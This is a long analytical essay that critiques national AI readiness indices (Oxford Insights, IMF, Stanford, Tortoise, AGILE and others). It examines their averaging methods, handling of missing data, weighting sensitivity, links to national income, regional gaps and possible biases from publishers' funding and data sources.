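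The last row uses a geometric average instead of an arithmetic one. An arithmetic average adds the scores and divides by how many there are, so A's 80 on policy can compensate for its 30 on languages. For a geometric average, you multiply the scores and take a root, which is the cube root when there are three pillars. This gives A 55.2 (the cube root of 80 × 70 × 30) and B 60.8 (the cube root of 60 × 50 × 75). With unequal weights, you raise each score to the power of its weight before multiplying. A geometric average is lower than an arithmetic one whenever the scores differ, and the gap grows as they become more uneven, so A's result drops by 4.8 points and B's by 0.9.

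The case for a geometric average is that some strengths can't replace others. A powerful data centre is of little use to a farmer who can't understand the service it runs. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index to a geometric average in 2010 so that a high income could no longer fully make up for short lives or poor schooling.

The main practical difficulty with a geometric average is that it multiplies the pillar scores, so a zero on any pillar makes the total zero. In the 2025 Oxford index, 18 countries score exactly 0 on Policy Capacity, among them Bolivia, Madagascar and Tuvalu. Under a geometric average, all 18 would tie for last place, even though Bolivia scores 44.98 on Public Sector Adoption. A publisher can avoid this by setting a minimum score above zero, but then the choice of minimum affects the ranking.

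### What happens when a figure is missing

Poorer and smaller countries often have no recent figure for some indicators, and gaps are common in African data. Suppose an index has ten equally weighted indicators and a country has figures for nine of them, averaging 50. On the tenth, similar countries average 35. The publisher has at least three options:

- **Count the gap as 0.** The country scores 45.
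- **Fill the gap with the peer average of 35.** The country scores 48.5.
- **Leave the indicator out and divide by nine.** The country scores 50.

Choosing zero instead of the peer average lowers the country's score by 3.5 points. In the 2025 Oxford index, 3.5 extra points would lift Kenya from 68th to 64th, and 3.5 fewer would drop it to 72nd.

Every way of handling a missing value involves a guess. Entering a zero assumes that the country has none of whatever the indicator measures, and using the peer average assumes that the country is typical of its peers. Leaving the indicator out is also a guess, because it gives the same result as assuming that the country does as well on the missing item as on everything else.

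Filling a gap in the data with an estimate is called imputation. In 2023, Oxford Insights left out countries that lacked data for half or more of the indicators. For each remaining country, it filled most gaps with the average of the country's peer group, meaning countries in the same region and World Bank income group. According to *Data Critique*, the 2024 edition followed the same rule.

Both editions used the World Bank's income groups in their calculations. A lower-middle-income African country with no figure for research spending, for example, received the average for lower-middle-income African countries. If the Bank then moved the country into another income group, the estimate would change even if its research spending hadn't. A move like Namibia's in 2025, when it dropped a group after UN demographers revised its population, could have this effect.

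Estimating missing data from peer countries can greatly affect a very small country's result. The World Bank classifies Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, as high-income. The only other high-income countries in the Oxford index's Pacific region in 2023 were Australia and New Zealand. More than 40% of Nauru's data was imputed, and under the peer-group rule most of those estimates would have come from these two countries. Nauru ranked 79th that year, ahead of Rwanda in 84th and Kenya in 101st, but it ranks 160th in the 2025 edition. The new criteria may explain part of that fall, but it is hard to believe that Nauru was ever better prepared for AI than Kenya.

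Nauru shows that the income label can raise a country's score as well as lower it. The peer-group rule pulls every country with missing data towards the middle of its group, so a poor country that has done unusually well scores too low and one that has done badly scores too high. The rule also builds a link between income and score into the index before anyone has looked at how the two are related.

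In 2023, 26 countries had more than 40% of their data filled in this way. Most were small or very poor, but the list included Taiwan, which came 19th. Many international bodies don't publish separate statistics for Taiwan, so its gaps probably had little to do with its ability to collect data.

For 11 countries or territories, including three of those 26, Oxford Insights could not fill some gaps with a peer average, because the country was alone in its group or no one in the group had a figure. It left those gaps out of the calculation. The United States and Canada were both on this list in 2023 and 2024. When a US figure was left out this way, the average of the other US figures stayed the same, while a missing figure for Zambia would normally have pulled its score towards those of its neighbours. This difference follows from the rule, and there is no sign that anyone intended it.

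Oxford Insights does not say in its January 2026 report how it handled missing data in the 2025 edition, so the peer-group rule is confirmed only for the previous two years. The 2024 edition excluded North Korea, Dominica, Micronesia, Monaco, Nauru, Palau and Tuvalu for lack of data, but the 2025 edition ranks all seven. Either the new indicators cover them better or Oxford Insights relaxed its data requirement.

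When researchers search government websites for an AI strategy and find nothing, they may record a zero, even if the government has a strategy that it never put online. The 18 zeros on Policy Capacity could include both governments with no strategy and governments whose strategy isn't online. Iida and colleagues invite governments to send in evidence for the 2026 edition, which should correct some of these errors, though mainly for governments with staff to spare.

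Other publishers handle missing data differently. The IMF withdrew nine countries' scores for lack of data, which avoids doubtful estimates but leaves those governments without a result. The OECD also imputes missing values, although its members are mostly wealthy and tend to have more complete statistics. A publisher can also estimate a missing value from the country's own earlier figures, or from other indicators that usually rise and fall with it. This uses more of what is known about the country and doesn't require assigning it to an income group.

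### Recalculating Tortoise's ranking

In *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) tested how much weights matter in the 2023 edition of Tortoise Media's Global AI Index. Tortoise scored 62 countries on seven criteria and combined the scores in a weighted sum. Research counted for 26% of the total, commercial ventures 24%, talent 15%, development 14%, infrastructure 11%, the operating environment 6% and government strategy 4%. Tortoise based the weights partly on how complete the data was, giving less weight to criteria with more gaps, and acknowledged that they were subjective.

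Campello and colleagues kept Tortoise's scores but replaced its weights with random ones many times. Each time, they recalculated the ranking and noted which country in each pair ranked higher. They then built a new ranking, placing one country above another if it had ranked higher more than half of the time. In a second test, the random weights had to follow Tortoise's order of importance, with research always counting most and government strategy least.

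| Place | Tortoise's ranking | Random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | United States | United States |
| 2 | China | China | China |
| 3 | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore |
| 4 | United Kingdom | South Korea | United Kingdom |
| 5 | Canada | Germany | Israel |
| 6 | South Korea | Canada | Switzerland |
| 7 | Israel | United Kingdom | Canada |
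| 8 | Germany | Finland | Germany |
| 9 | Switzerland | Japan | South Korea |
| 10 | Finland | Netherlands | Netherlands |

The top three countries kept their places under random weights, but the United Kingdom fell from fourth to seventh, and Israel and Switzerland dropped out of the top ten. Across all 62 countries, the new ranking reversed the order of about 30% of the pairs, more than 500 in total. At most 45 of those pairs could be within the original top ten, so nearly all the reversals involved at least one country ranked lower. Keeping Tortoise's order of importance reduced the share of reversed pairs only to 26%.

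Even a tiny change in the weights could alter the rankings. When Campello and colleagues raised the weight of infrastructure from 11% to 12% and lowered that of the operating environment from 6% to 5%, Canada and South Korea swapped places.

In the second test, the United Kingdom keeps fourth place under any typical set of weights that puts research first and commercial ventures second. Those priorities aren't odd for an index of who leads in AI, so the test counts against reading the United Kingdom's fall as evidence that Tortoise, a British company, favoured its own country. The United Kingdom's position does depend on those priorities, though, and someone who cared more about infrastructure or government strategy could reasonably put it lower.

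Random weights are also a harsh test. Some draws would have made government strategy count for more than research and talent combined, which hardly anyone would propose. Campello and colleagues accept that random weights ignore expert judgment about what matters. So the 30% is better read as the result of having no agreement on priorities than as a measure of Tortoise's error.

Campello and colleagues also looked for overlap between the criteria. Countries that did well on research usually did well on commercial ventures and development too, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match). These three criteria make up 64% of Tortoise's score, which Campello and colleagues regard as counting the same thing more than once. They recalculated the index with Tortoise's own weights and a formula, the Choquet integral, that gives less credit where criteria overlap. In the milder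 of two versions, about 21% of pairs of countries changed order, though the same ten countries stayed at the top.

Overlap between indicators may not be a fault. Child mortality and illiteracy also tend to occur together, and a country with both has two problems. Discounting correlated indicators makes sense if research and commercial ventures are two signs of one underlying ability, but much less sense if each is valuable for its own sake. The correlation doesn't show which is true, so using the formula replaces one judgment with another.

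Campello and colleagues took Tortoise's indicators, scales and estimates for missing data as given. Varying those too would probably move countries further. Their simulations show how often a country lands in each position when the weights change, and publishers could easily print this beside each rank. The range would be narrow and near the top for the United States, but for many countries in the middle of the table it would be so wide that a rise of three or four places means very little.

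## Do the indices agree, and do they mainly measure wealth?

Two studies have compared AI indices and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Levy Yeyati correlated the scores of seven indices and found that they mostly disagree. *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, July 2026) reports that five measures agree so closely that they all seem to track one thing, which the paper calls national AI capacity.

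Whether the indices agree matters for the charge that they embed the priorities of global powers. If they rank countries in much the same order, they could all reflect one set of priorities, but they could also all mostly measure how rich a country is. If the rankings differ widely, a critic has to say which index the charge is about.

### Putting the two findings on one scale

Levy Yeyati first compared the indices of Oxford Insights, the IMF, Stanford and Tortoise, plus the OECD's Going Digital toolkit, which covers digital technology in general. The average correlation between pairs of these five was 0.47. Adding the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI lowered the average to 0.33. Correlations between individual pairs ranged from 0.93 for Oxford Insights and the IMF to −0.44 for Stanford and the responsible AI index. The negative correlation would mean that countries that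 scored high on one tended to score low on the other.

Levy Yeyati overstates the disagreement in saying that averages like these mean that rankings "often disagree as much as they agree". Two unrelated indices, with a correlation of 0, would still put half of all pairs of countries in the same order by chance. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two indices with a correlation of 0.47 agree on about 66% of pairs, and two with a correlation of 0.93 agree on about 88%.

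Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues used different statistics. One is Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use to check whether the questions in a test measure the same trait. When all the measures are on a common scale, alpha depends only on the number of measures, k, and their average correlation, r:

alpha = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Their alpha was 0.93 with five measures, which implies an average correlation of about 0.73. By the same formula, Levy Yeyati's average correlation of 0.47 across five indices gives an alpha of 0.82, and 0.33 across seven gives 0.78. Researchers often accept anything above 0.7, so Levy Yeyati's indices would also count as consistent by this test. Alpha rises as measures are added, even if their average correlation stays the same.

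The other statistic comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of measures that captures the most variation between countries. The best combination would capture about 20% of the variation if the five measures were unrelated, and all of it if they were identical. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues got about 76%. An average correlation of 0.47 across five indices implies at least 58%.

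So the studies are closer than their headline figures suggest, but 0.73 and 0.47 are still a long way apart.

### Why the averages differ

The studies have only the Oxford and IMF indices in common. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues built their own composite from figures on investment, publications, talent and policy in Stanford's 2023 report, rather than using Stanford's vibrancy tool. Their other two measures were the UN's E-Government Development Index and fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people. Neither is about AI, so a strong common factor could be general digital development.

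Some of the five measures also contain the same data. The UN index combines scores for online public services, telecommunications and education. The IMF takes figures for all three from the same UN database, including six of the ten indicators in its Digital Infrastructure pillar. One of the six is fixed broadband subscriptions, which Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues count again as a separate measure. They acknowledge that the UN index is also partly a component of Oxford's, and they report checks that allow for the overlap, but the alpha of 0.93 is for all five measures without any adjustment. Some of the agreement therefore comes from counting the same data more than once.

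The studies also use different sets of countries. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues used about 149, from every income level. Stanford's tool covers 36, AGILE 40 and the OECD toolkit 44, so many of Levy Yeyati's correlations rest on a few dozen countries at most. Narrowing the range of countries usually lowers a correlation, because almost any measure of technology will put Denmark above Burundi, but two measures can easily disagree about Denmark and Finland. By the standard formula for this effect, a correlation of 0.73 drops to 0.47 if the chosen countries are only half as spread out on one index as the full set. That drop would account for the whole gap between the studies, but Levy Yeyati doesn't report the spreads needed to check whether it does.

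But a small sample can't be the only reason, since Stanford and Tortoise correlate at 0.88 across at most 36 countries. The choice of indicators seems to matter more. Oxford's infrastructure score correlates at 0.92 with the IMF's but only 0.44 with Stanford's. The IMF mostly counts connections per 100 people, while Stanford counts supercomputers, total computing power and semiconductor device exports, along with internet speed.

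Levy Yeyati objects that indices disagree even about the same subject, because their innovation and research scores correlate at only 0.58 on average. But some of these scores measure largely different things under the same label. The lowest correlation, 0.02, is between Stanford's research pillar, which covers papers, patents and AI models, and an IMF pillar that includes tariffs and bank lending.

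The correlation of −0.44 between the Stanford and responsible AI indices is harder to believe. The United States has by far the highest Stanford score and ranks fifth out of 138 on the responsible AI index. The United Kingdom ranks third on Stanford's index and fourth on the responsible AI index. Both countries should pull the correlation upwards, so the remaining countries would need a steep negative relationship to produce −0.44. Across the five countries whose scores Levy Yeyati prints for both indices, the correlation is about +0.2. Levy Yeyati also describes the responsible AI index as barely related to the others, yet its governance score correlates at 0.79 with Oxford's and 0.78 with the IMF's.

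There are probably at least two kinds of index. Oxford and the IMF mostly score conditions inside a country, and they agree closely, partly because they share data. Stanford and Tortoise give more weight to how much AI a country produces, and they also agree with each other. The two kinds agree only weakly, with a correlation of 0.32 between the IMF and Stanford. A flaw that lowers a country's IMF score will probably lower its Oxford score too, but may not affect its Stanford score.

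### India's ranks

India falls on both sides of this divide. In Levy Yeyati's data, it ranks 4th in Stanford's index and 10th in Tortoise's, but 45th in Oxford's and 65th in the IMF's. Levy Yeyati measures disagreement as the gap between a country's best and worst ranks, which is 61 places for India and 4 for the United States.

Subtracting ranks is misleading when the lists have different lengths. India ranks 34th of 40 countries on the AGILE Index, the Beijing researchers' governance index, so it is ahead of only six. Its 45th place at Oxford is in the top quarter. Relative to the length of each list, India's worst result is therefore on AGILE, although its raw rank is worst at the IMF.

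India's Stanford result depends heavily on its size. The default ranking uses national totals for measures such as AI papers, patents and newly funded companies, and India has about 1.4 billion people. Fattorini and colleagues report that small countries such as Singapore move up when users switch to figures per person. India placed third in the 2025 release, but far behind first. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives the United States 78.60 points, China 36.95, India 21.59 and fourth-placed South Korea 17.24.

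A change of method can move India within Stanford's ranking. Stanford HAI's *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking*, from November 2024, placed India in the top five for 2023. A year later, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shorter set of indicators. AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports a cut from 42 indicators to 23 and a new pillar for talent, one of India's strengths. Eastern Eye's *India ranks third in Stanford's global AI rankings* reports a rise from seventh place in 2023 to third in 2024. Seventh must be a recalculated rank, because the original release placed India higher for that year. Measured from the fourth place in Levy Yeyati's table, the rise is only one place.

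India ranks 27th in Oxford's 2025 index, even though Iida and colleagues give it 96 out of 100 on Policy Capacity, one of the highest scores in the world. Its lowest score, 54.85, is for Development and Diffusion, the pillar on the AI economy, where it ranks 25th. An investor choosing where to hire a thousand AI engineers would probably learn more from Stanford's ranking than from Oxford's, while a minister trying to get AI into ordinary firms would learn more from Oxford's Development and Diffusion pillar than from either overall rank.

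### How much of a score is income?

Levy Yeyati ran a regression for each index, predicting a country's score from the logarithm of its GDP per person and whether it is in Latin America and the Caribbean. For Oxford's index, the coefficient on log GDP per person is 7.0, so doubling GDP per person is associated with a score about 4.9 points higher (7.0 × ln 2). An increase from $1,000 to $64,000 per person, which is six doublings, is associated with a score about 29 points higher.

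Income and region together account for 39% of the variation in Oxford's scores (R-squared = 0.39). The table gives the results for all seven indices, along with the average scores for Latin America and for the rest of the world, on a scale where the top country scores 100.

| Index | Points per doubling of income | R-squared | Latin America's average | Rest of the world | Latin America's difference after adjusting for income |
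|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | 5.6 | 0.36 | 19 | 24 | −12.7 |
| Oxford | 4.9 | 0.39 | 50 | 56 | −9.0 |
| IMF | 4.7 | 0.43 | 55 | 61 | −6.4 |
| OECD Going Digital | 2.7 | 0.23 | 65 | 77 | −1.4 (could be chance) |
| Tortoise | 2.6 | 0.18 | 9 | 16 | −4.8 (could be chance) |
| AGILE | 2.2 | 0.33 | 58 | 77 | −10.0 |
| Stanford | 1.0 (could be chance) | 0.03 | none given | none given | −1.4 (could be chance) |

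On these figures, no index mainly measures wealth. Levy Yeyati goes further in the main text and calls the correlations with GDP per person "mostly rather weak", but that remark is based only on the innovation and research scores. The notes to the regressions describe most of the full indices as strongly linked to income, which is a fairer description of the Oxford, IMF and responsible AI results.

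Income also doesn't explain why the Oxford and IMF indices agree. If it accounts for about 40% of the variation in each index, removing its effect would still leave a correlation of about 0.88 between them. Even at 70%, the correlation would be about 0.77. Some of that will come from shared data, but the two indices clearly pick up differences between equally rich countries.

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues also argue that readiness is more than a proxy for wealth, because it still predicts e-government scores after they control for GDP per person. This is weak support, since the readiness scores are partly based on e-government data. They also report a standardised coefficient of 0.82 and an R-squared of 0.82 for a regression of e-government on readiness alone. One of these figures must be wrong, because R-squared with a single predictor is the square of the standardised coefficient, so a coefficient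 of 0.82 would give an R-squared of 0.67.

A link with wealth is not by itself evidence of bias. Electricity, fast networks and trained engineers cost money, so a good measure of readiness to use AI ought to rise with income. An index with no such link might not be measuring readiness. Stanford's index has almost no link to wealth, mainly because it rewards national size and covers few poor countries, and that hardly makes it fairer to Malawi, a low-income country of about 20 million people.

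To show bias, a critic would have to find that richer countries score higher than poorer ones that are equally able to use AI. In 2023 and 2024, Oxford filled gaps in its data with income-group averages, which is a more direct reason to suspect bias.

The responsible AI index has the steepest income slope of the seven, even though a South African organisation publishes it and it concentrates on human rights. This counts against treating the income link as a sign of Western priorities. Rich countries may protect people better from harmful AI, or they may just document their protections better, and the regression can't separate these explanations.

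### Latin America's gap, and some errors

Levy Yeyati blames much of Latin America's gap on poor measurement, but several of the paper's own numbers cannot be right.

For the regional averages, Levy Yeyati lists 58 Latin American and Caribbean countries and 306 others in the Oxford sample, a total of 364, though the world has fewer than 200 countries. The IMF sample totals 308 and the responsible AI sample 274. Most of the totals are about twice the number of countries the index covers, so countries were most likely entered twice. According to the notes, the OECD sample has "some repeated entries for robustness", but repeating an entry doesn't make a result more robust.

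Exact duplicates would leave the averages, coefficients and R-squared values unchanged, but they would make the results look more certain than they are. The reported p-values for Latin America's income-adjusted gap are 0.012 for the IMF and 0.024 for AGILE. If the regressions used doubled data, the correct values would be roughly 0.08 and 0.11, and neither gap would be significant at the usual 0.05 level. The gaps for Oxford and responsible AI would still be significant, at about 0.02. A merge that wrongly matched some countries' scores with other countries' incomes would be worse, because it would make the link with income look weaker than it is, so the 39% figure for Oxford may be too low.

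Other errors are smaller. According to a footnote, Stanford's tool includes no Latin American country, but the regression table gives a Latin American coefficient for it, which would be impossible to calculate without data from the region. The text puts Latin America at only 14% of the global benchmark on the IMF's index, but the regional average of 55 is about 90% of the global average of 61. Levy Yeyati dates the Oxford scores to 2023, but China's 23rd place matches the 2024 edition.

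Levy Yeyati also cites the AGILE Index as one that presents the region "in a more favorable light". On that index, Latin America averages 58 and everyone else averages 77. This 19-point gap is the widest of the six indices. After adjusting for income, only the responsible AI index has a larger gap. AGILE may well suit the region better in some way, but these scores don't show it.

The March 2026 version from the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) also makes a weaker claim about the region. In the abstract, Levy Yeyati still reports average correlations of 33–47% but says the region's countries underperform only "in certain rankings", whereas the earlier paper said the region trailed on every index. He now proposes a scorecard instead of an adaptive index, which would let countries choose some of their own criteria.

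The responsible AI result counts against the claim that the indices overlook Latin America's strengths. Levy Yeyati gives Brazil's and Chile's work on AI ethics as an example of what rankings built around patents and start-ups miss. An index of responsible AI should reward that work, yet the region's shortfall after adjusting for income is largest on that index. The raw gap is only 5 points, but it grows after the adjustment because much of the rest of the sample is poorer than Latin America, so the region's income predicts a higher score than it gets. The regional average can still hide good results in a few countries, and many of the region's states are small Caribbean islands with little AI policy.

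The 2025 Oxford index, which scores governments' use of AI and digital services separately, provides better evidence of overlooked strengths. Brazil ranks 4th in the world on that pillar and Peru 8th, both ahead of Germany and the United Kingdom. Peru's strength there has little effect on its overall rank of 60th, because infrastructure and the AI economy, where it scores 45.52 and 31.57, together make up half of the final score.

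Some of the region's weakness is surely real. IDB's *Will AI boost productivity or widen inequality?* reports, from a study with the technology firm NTT DATA, that around 80% of firms in the region already use AI tools. But only 23% of organisations see any economic benefit, 6% see a significant one, and many lack the skills and governance to get past pilot projects. An index that looks only at formal strategies and patents would miss how many firms use AI, but counting all of those firms as ready would overstate their readiness. Without the same survey in other regions, we cannot tell whether the rankings overstate or understate how far behind Latin American firms are.

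## Where do the priorities of powerful states enter the scores?

Income accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the Oxford and IMF scores. Some of the rest reflects real differences, because equally rich countries can differ a great deal in how well they use AI. But publishers also shape the scores before calculating them, when they choose a question, indicators, data sources and a list of countries. A powerful state's priorities could enter through any of these choices or through the publisher's funding.

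### The question

A government can build AI, buy it, govern it or refuse it. The Stanford and Tortoise indices mostly reward building AI. The IMF's index rewards readiness to adopt it, which for most countries means buying it, and the Global Index on Responsible AI rewards governing it. A country that sensibly follows one of these courses can still score badly on an index that rewards another.

The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), shows how much the choice of what to count can exclude. It lists projects through which governments build AI capacity at home to depend less on foreign suppliers, but it doesn't rank countries. Where the budget is public, a project qualifies if the government puts in at least $2 million for computing infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. Laws regulating AI and contracts for ready-made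 commercial AI normally don't count, so a health ministry that rents an excellent diagnostic tool would add nothing to its country's entry.

Iida and colleagues note that an American executive order of July 2025 promoted exports of the country's AI technology as a way to stay dominant. A list of governments trying to rely less on foreign technology would help American exporters, and it would also help officials in Nairobi or Brasília who are looking for partners. CNAS set low thresholds for its catalogue to avoid mistaking a small budget for a lack of ambition. The catalogue currently leaves out the United States and China, so readers cannot use it to check how far the two leaders depend on others.

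Refusing AI is the hardest choice to get credit for. The Oxford index's Public Sector Adoption pillar covers governments that test AI and expand what works. A ministry that tested a tool and dropped it would be following the same approach, but Iida and colleagues don't mention any credit for doing so. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, argued in 2023 that treating AI as a race leaves little room to ask whether the race is worth winning. It suggested that a different framing might include press freedom, the rule of law, economic equality and education outside science and engineering. An index based on those would be quite different, but not obviously less Western, since the Nordic countries would probably lead it.

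### The indicators

The priorities of powerful states may have entered the 2024 Oxford index through its indicator for ethical AI principles, which, according to Puerta Pereira, looked for alignment with the OECD's. A country whose principles came from religious law, or from ideas about duties to the community, could presumably lose marks even if those principles protected people well. A real example of a careful national code that scored badly for this reason would strengthen the criticism. The OECD's principles also have support beyond the rich countries that wrote them. In 2019 the G20, which includes China, India, Brazil and South Africa, endorsed AI principles drawn from them.

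The same edition leaned towards the start-up model of business. It counted AI and other technology "unicorns" (private companies worth at least $1 billion) and measured the supply of venture capital and the time firms spend dealing with government regulations. These indicators would not count AI built by a state laboratory or an old engineering firm, even if it were the best in the country.

Much of this came from older rankings. In *Global indicators and AI policy*, Erkkilä (2023) compared three AI indices with established rankings of competitiveness, innovation and human capital. In the edition of the Oxford index he examined, only three of 42 indicators were specific to AI: whether a country had an AI strategy, how many AI unicorns it had, and how many AI papers its researchers published. New publishers need data and credibility, so they borrow both from established ones. As a result,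 Erkkilä argues, AI policy comes to look like a contest for talent and investment, and other possibilities, such as regulating AI globally, are overlooked. On his account, priorities could get into an index without anyone pushing for them.

Erkkilä also describes a separate ranking of 34 countries on responsible use of AI, which Oxford Insights tried out in 2020. The United States and the United Kingdom, both near the top of the main index, did poorly on it. Oxford Insights left the ranking out of the 2021 edition and said it would return the following year as a standalone project. Erkkilä objects that including it could have changed the main ranking significantly.

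The omission has an ordinary explanation, though it is convenient for two powerful states. Oxford Insights had warned in 2020 that worldwide data on responsible use was hard to find, and it could not have averaged results for 34 countries into an index that covered far more. It had also published the results, including Britain's poor marks, which would be odd for a firm protecting British interests.

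The 2025 edition's Governance pillar covers some of the same topics. When countries are sorted by their published scores on this pillar, Saudi Arabia ranks 6th, the United Kingdom 7th, China 10th and the United States 27th, behind Viet Nam, Uruguay and the Philippines. EU members take 14 of the 26 places above the United States, and Iida and colleagues credit the EU's AI legislation for part of Western Europe's strength. If the pillar reflects any power's priorities, they are more likely to be the EU's than those of the United States. But China's and Saudi Arabia's high scores suggest that scores depend mostly on having rules and institutions in place, whatever the political system.

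### The source data

An index can also reflect the outlook of whoever gathered its data. Some of the economic doctrine in the IMF's index was already in the data it borrowed. Puerta Pereira's list of sources shows that the IMF's figures on tariffs and capital movements come from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favours free markets. The figures on flexible wages come from the World Economic Forum, which surveys business executives. Trade unions might give a different answer about which wage systems help people adapt to AI.

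Private companies are another large source of data. By Erkkilä's count, they supplied 31% of the data sources in the Oxford index and 72% of those in Tortoise's, while international organisations supplied 40% and 10%. Tortoise used data from LinkedIn, GitHub, Google and Crunchbase, all American companies.

Chatham House points out that more than a dozen of Tortoise's indicators relied on a LinkedIn dataset, as did a Stanford ranking of AI skills. LinkedIn's users describe their own skills, and some exaggerate. The site is also much more popular in some countries than in others, so an engineer without a profile may not be counted. Stanford's figures on how many organisations use AI came from a voluntary online survey of several thousand executives by the consultancy McKinsey, which did not release the raw data or the detailed method. Chatham House adds that citation counts can under-represent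 researchers in the Global South.

These sources probably favour countries where American platforms are popular, which is different from favouring American policy. India has more LinkedIn members than any country except the United States, so its scores may well be higher as a result. China's should be lower, especially since LinkedIn closed its last app for the mainland in 2023. But Tortoise still ranks China second, so either the effect is small or China's other strengths outweigh it.

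### An audit of the African data

*Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (Diallo, Smith and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed check on source data, but it covers an old edition of the Oxford index, from 2022. That edition scored 52 of the African Union's 55 members, leaving out Somalia, Equatorial Guinea and the Sahrawi Republic, which belongs to the African Union but not to the UN. No other index in the study covered nearly as many members, but the data behind the scores had large gaps.

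One indicator measured the quality of engineering and technology education using the QS World University Rankings. QS ranked 1,500 universities, and the African ones were all in South Africa or Egypt. Another ranking, from Shanghai, relies less on surveys of academics' opinions and included universities from five African countries in its top 1,000. Switching to it would have helped a few countries, but most African states would still have had no ranked university.

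The open-data indicator had a simpler problem. Its source covered only 23 African states, and countries it left out scored zero. If the 2022 index had the same structure as the 2023 edition, this indicator made up about 2.2% of the final score, so a country that deserved 50 out of 100 on it and received 0 lost about 1.1 points. Kenya, which had a middling score of 40.36 that year, would not have climbed far with one extra point. Several errors of that size would matter more, and they would mostly hurt the same countries.

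Good scores could also be misleading. Mauritius came 57th, the best result in Africa, but Diallo and colleagues argue that its good marks for data hid weaknesses in its data protection rules. They think the index underrated Kenya's government, which had put a lot of effort into creating good conditions for AI. They also found that Stanford's 2021 AI Index Report listed Kenya and Tunisia as the only African countries with AI strategies announced or in progress, although Mauritius had published one in 2018 and Egypt in 2019. Stanford didn't correct this until 2023.

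Oxford Insights has since changed its index considerably. By 2023 it generally filled gaps in the data with averages from similar countries rather than zeros, though this has its own problems. The 2025 edition uses new indicators and includes Somalia, in 164th place, and Equatorial Guinea, in 187th, but still omits the Sahrawi Republic. Mauritius and Kenya, 33 places apart in 2022, are now 67th and 68th. This is consistent with the criticism that the old index misjudged both countries, but Kenya also published an AI strategy in 2025, so the narrower gap may be due as much to changes in Kenya as to changes in the index.

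The audit is good evidence of bias against countries with sparse statistics. It is weaker evidence about the priorities of powerful states, since these errors could all have happened without a powerful state wanting them. But the effect on a country can be much the same. Rich countries pay for more surveys and have more universities that foreign academics have heard of, so an index that relies on existing data will usually describe them better.

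### The list of countries

Some countries never get a score. Levy Yeyati reports that Stanford's vibrancy tool leaves out Latin America altogether, though his own results cast some doubt on that. Even if it includes some of the region, the tool covers only 36 countries, among them the large economies of North America, Europe and Asia, so it leaves out most of the 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean. Diallo and colleagues found data on only 16 African countries in the 2023 edition of Stanford's wider AI Index Report.

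Leaving a country out of an index can be more honest than inventing its figures, but a short list misleads when people treat it as the whole world. A report on AI in Latin America by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, names Stanford's tool first among the indices that can measure a country's progress, followed by Oxford's and the IMF's. A minister in Honduras or Paraguay who looked for a model in Stanford's ranking would find mostly rich countries, and very few with budgets or institutions like their own.

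Stanford's tool needs detailed data on patents, investment and hiring, which is hard to get for small economies. That is a reasonable explanation for why it covers few countries, and there is no sign that the US government chose them. But with so few countries included, the tool can't show which poor countries are doing surprisingly well.

### The makers and their money

Most of the well-known indices come from Europe and North America. Chatham House found that Western institutions compile a disproportionate share of the data and indicators, and that the experts who staff and advise some indices are mostly men. The field also tends to draw its data from a small group of organisations. Erkkilä cites research showing that three older rankings, of competitiveness, innovation and talent, took 87% of their data from the same ten organisations, including 42% from the World Economic Forum alone.

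The clearest link to a government is in the AGILE Index. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* that a national science and technology programme in China and Beijing's municipal science commission funded their work. The lead author, Yi Zeng, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and sits on a national committee for AI governance, so he has helped advise on some of the policies that his index scores. But he has also served on the UN's advisory body on AI.

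The Western indices raise different worries. Oxford Insights is a consultancy whose chief executive writes of supporting many governments on AI, so some of the governments it ranks are probably clients. Having clients among them would give it a reason to avoid upsetting governments, and also a reason to find shortcomings that its advice could fix. The steering committee of Stanford's AI Index includes academics and people from industry, among them a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, according to *Internet Reviews*, a column for academic librarians. If these arrangements affect the scores, the influence is more likely to be commercial than governmental.

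### Does the maker's country decide where China ranks?

If powerful states controlled the indices, we would expect British and American publishers to underrate China and Chinese publishers to underrate the United States.

| Index | Maker's country | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise 2023 | United Kingdom | 1st | 2nd |
| Oxford 2024 | United Kingdom | 1st | 23rd |
| Oxford 2025 | United Kingdom | 1st | 8th |
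| Stanford, 2025 release | United States | 1st | 2nd |
| AGILE 2024 | China | 1st | 2nd |
| AGILE 2025 | China | 2nd | 1st |

The widest disagreement is between two British publishers. Tortoise ranked China second in 2023, and Oxford Insights ranked it 23rd in 2024. Stanford, an American university, and a Chinese state-funded team both ranked it in the top two. What each index measures explains more of this variation than its maker's nationality, which explains very little. Tortoise and Stanford look at how much AI a country produces, while Oxford Insights looks at what its government does with AI.

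China ranks low in the 2025 Oxford index mainly because of one pillar, Public Sector Adoption, where it scored 49.02, well below its scores on the other five. A score of 80 on that pillar, close to India's and South Korea's, would have raised its total from 76.27 to 80.92 and put it second. Iida and colleagues tell readers that China's rank is probably too low, which a publisher that wanted to hold China back would be unlikely to do.

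The AGILE Index is the only one of these to rank China above the United States, and it did so only in its second edition. Zeng and colleagues attribute the change mainly to looser American policy, including the repeal of a 2023 executive order on safe AI, and describe China's policies as more consistent and stable. A team with Chinese state funding might find that last judgment easy to make. But the British index's Governance pillar also puts China well ahead of the United States, which suggests that the Chinese team was not simply favouring its own side. Someone outside both countries could settle the matter by rescoring the same laws and policies without seeing the original scores.

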